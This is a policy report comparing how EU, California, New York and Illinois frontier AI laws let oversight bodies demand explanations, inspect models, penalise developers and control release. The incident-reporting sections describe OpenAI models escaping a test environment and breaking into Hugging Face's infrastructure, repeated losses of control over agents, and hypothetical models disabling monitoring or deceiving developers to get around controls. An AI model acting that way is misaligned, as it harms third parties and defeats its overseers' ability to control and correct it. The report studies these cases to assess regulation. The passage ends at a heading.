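# What frontier AI laws let oversight bodies do: duties to explain, penalties, corrective orders and power over release, 2024 to 2026

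## What accountability means and which laws are compared

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union adopted the earliest of these laws in 2024, as part of its AI Act. California followed with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

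These laws require similar documents. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found four obligations in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce those risks. The laws differ far more in what a public authority may do once the developer has written its documents. Some officials can read a report and pass it on, while others can test the model, order changes to it, or have it taken off the market. Scholars of government study such differences as questions of accountability.

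### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an audit office, a parliament or a single superior. Bovens wanted a narrower definition that an observer can check, because "accountability" in political speech often means little more than good conduct by powerful people, which he thought too vague for analysis. He was writing about public officials in the European Union, but the definition also fits companies fairly well. In this report, the actor is an AI developer and the forum is an oversight body, the public authority to which the developer answers.

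This definition requires the account to go to a specific forum that can examine it, so publication alone is not enough. A company can post hundreds of pages on its website without anyone having the job of reading them, and Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability.

Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences. Some scholars count reporting and debate as enough, but Bovens replies that an actor with nothing to fear is merely supplying information. The possibility of a penalty is enough, even if nobody has ever paid a fine. He also counts bad publicity as a consequence. That makes sense for government ministers, but it would let almost any disclosure law qualify, since any published safety report can embarrass the company that wrote it. A stricter and more useful test for comparing statutes is whether the legislature has given a particular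 official the power to impose a formal consequence.

Someone other than that official can receive the account. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who expose failures and leave parliament to press the minister. California divides the work similarly. Its Office of Emergency Services receives reports of dangerous incidents, only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, and any penalty has to come through a court.

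Derick Brinkerhoff's *Taking Account of Accountability* (2001), a paper for the US foreign aid agency, divides accountability into answerability and enforcement. Answerability is the obligation to respond to questions about what happened and why. Enforcement is the ability to impose a sanction when the answers reveal misconduct.

Suppose a café owner has to keep a log of refrigerator temperatures and show it to the health inspector. The inspector can ask how warm the refrigerator was on Tuesday and why the staff served the chicken despite that temperature. This makes the owner answerable, but enforcement begins only if the inspector can also fine the owner or close the kitchen.

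Brinkerhoff calls answerability without sanctions weak accountability, and adds that sanctions nobody applies also weaken it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a survey of the research from Cambridge University Press, argues that one part of an accountability relationship can be strong while another is weak. A detailed account may lead to no debate and no threat of sanctions, and a forum with large formal powers may lack the time, expertise or will to use them. Comparing statutes can therefore establish what an authority may do, but gives only limited evidence of what it will do. In December 2026 there is little other evidence, because the EU's enforcement powers are four months old and two of the three state laws have yet to take effect.

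### Five powers

"Enforcement" covers several quite different things, and so does the questioning that comes before it. The frontier AI laws and the proposals around them involve five kinds of power:

- Receiving an explanation. The developer publishes or files an account of its risks, safeguards or incidents.
- Questioning and inspecting. The authority can demand further information, test the model, or rely on a compulsory audit.
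- Penalising. The developer pays money for a false statement, a missing document or a broken commitment.
- Requiring correction. An authority or court directs the developer to make a specific change to its conduct or safeguards.
- Controlling release. An authority decides whether a model may reach the market or stay there.

The EU has the widest range of these powers. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require risk mitigation, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It lists no power to approve a model before release.

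These powers differ in kind, and the sequence in which they are listed is only a rough guide to their severity. A company with billions of dollars in revenue might well prefer a $1 million fine to an order to rebuild a safeguard before its next launch. A small fine can matter a good deal if it comes with a public finding that the company lied.

Control over release needs finer distinctions than the other powers. A release ban is a statutory rule that forbids release under stated conditions. The developer first judges whether those conditions hold, and can go ahead if no official acts. An approval power requires an authority to decide before release, so the model stays off the market until the authority approves it. A withdrawal order comes after people have started using the model. A court may achieve some of the same results through an injunction, which orders someone to do something or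 stop doing it.

Approval also does not fit neatly into Bovens's definition. He treats accountability as happening after the fact and separates it from control, which includes orders and other ways of steering conduct in advance. Yet he lists a forum's veto among the possible consequences for an actor. A regulator that decides on releases fits both descriptions, because it would judge testing the developer had already done and use that judgement to decide what the developer could do next.

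### Why a duty is not a power

Laws can impose duties on developers and give powers to authorities. Legislatures often create the two together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a statute can impose a demanding duty and still give officials little power to respond to a breach.

For a year, the EU imposed duties on developers of the most advanced AI models but could not fine them for ignoring those duties. From 2 August 2025, developers had to notify the European Commission of these models and assess and reduce their risks. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In the meantime, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received information and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

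California's law has another kind of gap, a permanent one between the duties it imposes and the penalties it allows. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, to publish a report when it releases a new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The civil penalty clause covers only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $300 million that trained a qualifying model and skipped the report would break the law, but the Attorney General could not use the Act's penalty clause against it. Some other California statute might still apply to the company.

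Small changes in drafting can also shift a power between the developer and the regulator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The Illinois law copies most of that sentence but adds a reference to the agency's agreement. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) interprets this to mean that any other schedule needs the agency's consent. On that reading, Illinois officials can refuse a slower timetable, a power that California officials lack.

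Four questions bring out such differences, and they apply to every provision in the comparison:

1. Who holds the power?
2. What triggers it?
3. When does it apply, before release or after?
4. What happens if the developer refuses?

Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty in SB 53. The penalty applies if a document is missing or non-compliant, or if the developer makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. The Attorney General can seek it after the violation, whether or not the model is on the market. If the developer refuses to pay, the Attorney General has to win a civil action. The clause does not restrict the model itself, which can stay on sale while the case runs.

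How much a power is worth often depends on what happens when a developer refuses to comply, which is the easiest question to overlook. If a developer can ignore a request for information without consequence, the authority has no more power to obtain it than any member of the public.

### The laws and their status

The United States had no federal statute of this kind when CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026, so the American laws compared here are state laws. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

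| Law | Adoption or signature | Start dates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 | In force |
| California SB 1047 | None | None | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet in force |
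| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027. Framework and audit duties: 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet in force |

The three enacted state laws share their main thresholds. A frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count in SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 therefore joins the category in 2027.

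All three laws also centre on catastrophic risk. In SB 53 this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Great harm caused in another way, such as through bad medical advice to millions of people, would fall outside the definition. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is already publicly available in similar form. The EU's concept is wider and, as CSIS notes, includes large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and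 environmental harm.

The laws differ more in their choice of overseer than in their thresholds. California and Illinois chose their emergency management agencies, while New York chose its financial regulator. From January 2027, a large developer active in all three states and in Europe will answer to those three agencies, three attorneys general and the AI Office. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, since each of them may apply its own criteria to the same conduct.

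#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act began as a European Commission proposal in 2021, and lawmakers reworked it in 2023 to deal with generative models. Developers of all general-purpose models have some documentation duties. The safety duties apply to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the Act has no revenue test, so a small company with a very capable model can come under the full rules. Developers of models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office says it prefers to start with compliance dialogues and use its formal powers only when dialogue is not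 enough.

#### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of those models. The Attorney General would have enforced it, and a new Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency would have helped set its thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and then convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 1047 remains the fullest American draft of a law whose duties begin before training and extend to shutting a model down.

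#### California's SB 53

Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries, and the Attorney General enforces the law.

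Neither body can change who the law covers. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025). This matters because a threshold based on a fixed number of computing operations can fail to cover the most dangerous models as training methods change.

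#### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature then pass agreed changes, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

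This report therefore compares two versions of the RAISE Act. The June 2025 version applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power, and it contained a release ban. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the thresholds and much of the language of California's SB 53. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can issue regulations, including ones that add reporting requirements, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable authority under SB 53. The New York Attorney General brings the main enforcement actions, and the new office can impose small daily fines for missing or false registration filings.

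#### Illinois's SB 315

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored Illinois's SB 315. The General Assembly passed it on 29 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. (Latham & Watkins date the signing to 7 July, but Maggie Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), a news report of the ceremony, gives 6 July.) The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security oversees the law jointly with the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties.

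Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, including a registration rule. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that the Senate sent to the House, forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. A developer can meet this licence-like requirement without showing that its model is safe, because the statement covers matters such as the company's identity, addresses, ownership and contacts. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit start on 1 January 2028. The audit is the first that any American state has required of AI developers. A company that becomes "large" after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

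## Duties to explain risks and report incidents

Frontier AI laws require developers to publish some documents, send others to an authority in confidence, and justify changes to plans they have already published.

### What developers must publish

Section 22757.12 of California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, its own document on managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature listed ten topics, and the framework has to describe how the developer approaches each of them:

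1. Incorporating national, international and industry standards.
2. Defining and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
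6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures.
7. Securing unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and tampering.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Running internal governance that makes sure staff follow these processes.
10. Managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

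The developer must describe an approach to each topic, but the statute sets no standard for how good the approach must be. A developer could probably satisfy the fifth item by explaining why it rarely uses outside assessors.

The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer publishes before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified model. For a frontier developer below the $500 million revenue line, the report needs only a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns catastrophic risk. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in the "system card" or "model card" that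 most of them already publish with a new model.

A company can publish the report at the moment of release, so nobody outside it gets time to read the report beforehand. A model that stays inside the company needs no report, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer makes the first decision about what to redact, and SB 53 provides no routine review of that decision.

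New York copied most of this. Its amended RAISE Act requires a developer to describe how it "handles" the ten topics, while California's SB 53 uses the word "approaches". Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, thinks the change may have no practical effect, though it could suggest that developers are more strongly expected to do what they describe. The June 2025 version was stricter. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, it required a "safety and security protocol" that specified protections, described testing procedures in detail and designated senior staff responsible for compliance.

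Illinois also follows the California model, and adds a requirement that large developers provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as a way to make claims about models easier to verify.

### Internal use: reports in confidence

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. SB 53 deals with this stage mainly through confidential filings. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Cal OES must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where developers submit the summaries.

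The statute requires a developer to file a summary of its assessments but does not prescribe the assessments themselves. The developer must still follow its own framework, which must cover internal use, so if the framework promises regular testing, it has to do some. But it largely decides how often to test and what to measure. New York and Illinois require the same kind of filing, and both allow a schedule other than quarterly only if the regulator agrees.

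Since the filings are confidential, outsiders depend on what companies volunteer. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found that developers' disclosures about delegating AI research to AI agents were sporadic and hard to compare. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Both figures suggest heavy use of agents, but they don't show which company has delegated more. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a common set of measures that companies would report to government or include in their statutory safety reports.

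Even in a common format, reports would be hard to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that an outsider without access to the internal models and surrounding infrastructure can confirm little beyond what the developer chooses to show. It nevertheless argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, and suggests that they publish redacted versions of their quarterly filings, which would take little extra work because the filings are already prepared. That proposal seems sensible, but I would not rely on the claim about incentives.

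In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company falsely told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

### What the EU requires

The EU relies much more on documents that go to the regulator. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Annex XI requires the documentation to cover, among other things, the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the developer trained it and on what data, the computing power used, and known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of models with systemic risk must also include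 their evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The public gets much less under Article 53, mainly a summary of the training content.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires a company to describe its risk management and then follow that description. Under Article 55, a company can describe its practice accurately and still fail to comply because the practice is poor.

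The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a detailed, voluntary guide that developers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories write two main safety documents: a safety and security framework, which covers the company's general method, and a model report, which applies that method to one model. They send the model report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, with a short extension available in some cases.

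In the model report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must also describe the model's behaviour, its evaluations and safeguards, and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 requires a transparency report that summarises assessments and results, but it does not require a comparable argument that the model is safe enough to release.

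Confidentiality rules also differ between the EU and California. The AI Office receives the framework and model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories publish summarised versions only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A European official may therefore know much more than a Californian one about the same model, while the public may learn more from the document published for California.

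### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

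The first three require actual harm, and only the fourth covers a warning sign. Stealing a leading model's weights would not trigger a report under the first if the thief had not yet used them to hurt anyone.

The deadlines vary more than the definitions:

| Law | Ordinary deadline | What starts the clock | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
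| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Same 24-hour rule |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Same 24-hour rule |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

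New York's second trigger, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, may matter more than its shorter reporting period. Suppose that on a Monday an engineer finds signs in the logs that a model disabled its monitoring and hid the fact, and the company spends three weeks confirming it. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended. In New York the 72 hours would start on Monday if the logs already supported a reasonable belief, so putting off a formal conclusion would not extend the deadline.

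The 24-hour notice goes to whichever law enforcement or public safety authority is appropriate for the danger, which may not be the agency that receives ordinary reports. In Illinois, ordinary reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. Developers can choose to comply with those rules instead, and California might then receive no report. New York has a similar arrangement but, as Cooley notes, requires developers to send its regulator copies of their federal reports when they file them.

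A Californian report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items under the European Code, among them the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the evidence of the model's involvement, and the company's response. A root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses can follow after the initial report. The developer sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. (The AI Act's Article 73 has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) keeps the two regimes apart.)

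#### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Attorney General's complaint describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Many people would expect a frontier AI law to cover this kind of event.

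*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident involving OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That is unsurprising given the law's definitions. The models were out of OpenAI's control, but the third category of reportable incident requires death or bodily injury. The fourth category, which covers deception of the developer, is a closer call. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit" that deception, and an evaluation of hacking skill might not fall within the exclusion. Even then, someone would have to show both the deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk.

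In Europe, by contrast, the attack was reportable under the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), which notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The Code puts serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, in a separate category with a five-day deadline. Herbosch and Bastians warn that future incidents may not be reportable even in Europe.

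New York's and Illinois's shorter 72-hour deadlines would probably not have helped, because they apply only to events that meet the definition both states copied from California. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself called in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

The case also exposes a weakness in every deadline that depends on what the developer knows, because poor monitoring delays discovery and therefore the report. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks.

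The Attorney General also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it pointed to a detailed technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and notices to affected organisations. Both accounts could be partly right, since OpenAI may have explained one incident at length and said little about the others. It is unclear how many of the 80 would have met SB 53's definition, though the injury requirement probably excludes most of them.

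In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services should begin publishing an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may show how many reports arrived but not which companies sent them. Illinois's first summary is due in 2029.

### Justifying a change

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so that it cannot quietly rewrite the framework. New York and Illinois have the same rule. Signatories of the EU Code attach a changelog to every update, describing the change and the reasons for it, and must give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

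Under all of the state laws, a developer that departs from its framework, for example by skipping a promised test, has broken its commitment even if it explains why. It can, however, change the framework first and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change.

The best evidence on how well companies explain such changes comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, he checked whether someone reading the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

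Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account. From those accounts, readers could not have identified 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). The figure falls to 30% if a company only has to mention the general class of commitments that changed. For about a third of the changes, therefore, the company named the class but not the specific change, for example by saying that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive without saying which ones.

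Companies also failed to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52% on the strict test). Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, and the people who write changelogs may simply be keener on the new commitments than on the old ones.

SB 53 has not visibly improved matters, though the sample is far too small to show an effect either way. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. xAI stands out because it published no account of any of its four traced revisions, including one completed in June 2026 that contained 44 material changes by Zhu's count. That does not establish a violation, because SB 53 leaves "material modification" undefined and Zhu was not testing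 legal compliance, but an enforcement lawyer would have an obvious reason to examine the revision.

The exact percentages warrant caution. Language models did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The models also disagreed fairly often about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, which is the difference between the 64% and 30% figures. When Zhu counted by section instead of by individual commitment, the strict rate fell to 49%. SB 53 also doesn't govern all the documents he studied. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a separate compliance framework whose wording closely follows the statute.

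A company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A redline, which is a copy with all edits marked, would provide much of this information with little effort, but readers would still have to pick out the material edits.

### A vague framework published on time

Suppose a large developer publishes its framework on schedule and covers all ten topics. For thresholds, it says it will strengthen safeguards when a model shows "significantly elevated" biological capabilities, but it does not define the phrase or name a test. Can anyone reject the framework?

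Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the rate of 2020 to 2024. Zhu found that a later version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. An outsider could at least try to check whether a model had crossed the first threshold. Under the later version, the company has much more room to decide that itself.

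In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty under section 22757.15 if it fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document". The word "compliant" must refer to the document's content, since otherwise the legislature could have penalised only missing documents. A developer can therefore publish its framework on time and still break the law. A document that omitted thresholds altogether would surely be non-compliant.

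Whether vague thresholds also fail is less clear. The Attorney General could argue that a developer that writes only "significantly elevated" has not described how it defines or assesses anything. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting". The developer could reply that the statute sets no minimum level of precision. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports that reply in its analysis, where it wrote that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

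The developer probably has the better argument if its framework describes an actual process, even a loose one such as a panel of experts who judge each model, but a weaker one if it only restates the statutory topic. Either way, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court. The Office of Emergency Services does not approve the framework and cannot send it back for improvement.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make. Officials have little means of making that choice under SB 53, because no agency has the power to issue rules on what a framework must contain. Non-binding guidance, a court ruling or an amendment could each supply a standard.

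New York is better placed because its new office might use its rulemaking power to require more specific thresholds. But such a rule would apply to all developers and would not let the office refuse one company's framework. Illinois will have independent auditors check compliance from 2028, but an auditor may find that a company faithfully followed a vague framework.

EU rules offer the clearest basis for objecting. The Code calls for measurable risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities, or for other appropriate criteria where tiers are unsuitable. The phrase "significantly elevated" would probably not meet that standard. The AI Office could also conclude that the developer had failed in its underlying duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and use its enforcement powers. But the developer does not need the AI Office to accept its framework before releasing the model, so it could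 release the model while officials were still reviewing the framework.

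## Powers to question developers and inspect models

A framework or model report contains what the developer chose to include. To learn more, an official needs the power to make the developer answer questions or to test the model. Similarly, a food inspector can ask a café why Tuesday is missing from its refrigerator temperature log, or can measure the temperature directly.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The figure depends on how the testers worded the requests, how often they tried again after a refusal, and whether the company's filters were running. Officials can learn these details by asking, but they would still be relying on the company that ran the tests. If they can send the model their own requests, they can check the result themselves.

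The EU lets its regulator question developers and inspect their models. The American state laws give their agencies almost no power to do either, although Illinois will require developers to hire private auditors.

### Requests for information in the EU

*Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation that the Act already requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The AI Office may talk to the developer first but does not have to. A request does not require evidence of a violation, and the Commission can make one before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

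A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Joel Christoph, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow, gives a lower ceiling of 1% for failures to cooperate in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), but Article 101 of the Act has a single ceiling.)

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

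Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that not every developer received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

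According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer a request from the AI Office receives a second one, and risks a fine for silence only if it ignores that too. EU competition law is similar. A company may decline a "simple" request, though it must not give a misleading answer, and a formal decision makes an answer compulsory. The AI Office seems to have borrowed this practice, though the AI Act does not require two rounds. A developer can therefore gain some time by staying silent, which matters if it plans to release a model within weeks.

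In October, Virkkunen said publicly that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, names the two companies as recipients and links the requests to cases in which their models broke into outside organisations' systems. These may be the same requests as those of August, since the subjects match closely. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and demanded more information. No state agency can make such a follow-up demand under the American laws.

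Before the powers took effect, Christoph asked whether the Office would question developers routinely or wait for something to go wrong. In August the Office did some of both, sending copyright questions widely and safety questions after a summer of serious incidents. Christoph also notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice and to send more requests to those that do not. Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed.

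### Testing a model under Article 92

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board gives advice and cannot block an evaluation. The Office needs one of two grounds:

- It wants to assess whether a developer complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
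- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category.

The Office must request information before it evaluates a model on the first ground, but it can start with an evaluation on the second. The article mentions expert alerts as a particular reason for an investigation on the second ground, but does not require one. The Commission can then ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send a model prompts and receive its replies, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

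That phrase left much open, but the European Commission settled most of it in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials may ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The public version of a model usually runs behind filters. A tester who can reach only that version learns how well the whole product resists misuse, but may not find out what the model can do when someone gets past the filters or steals the weights.

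The regulation also lets the Commission set a minimum speed and capacity for its access, so a developer cannot offer a connection too slow for thousands of trials. The Commission can make the developer stop logging its activity where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. A company that could read the test questions might train its model to handle those questions and little else. Companies also use logs to detect intruders, though, and the regulation allows logging to be switched off only to the extent necessary.

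The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, supported the broad access powers when the regulation was still a draft. A developer might argue that the Commission has gone beyond the Act, since Article 92 names source code but not weights or hosting infrastructure. The Commission probably has the better argument, because Article 92 lists source code as an example of "further appropriate technical means" and does not limit access to it.

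#### Who does the testing

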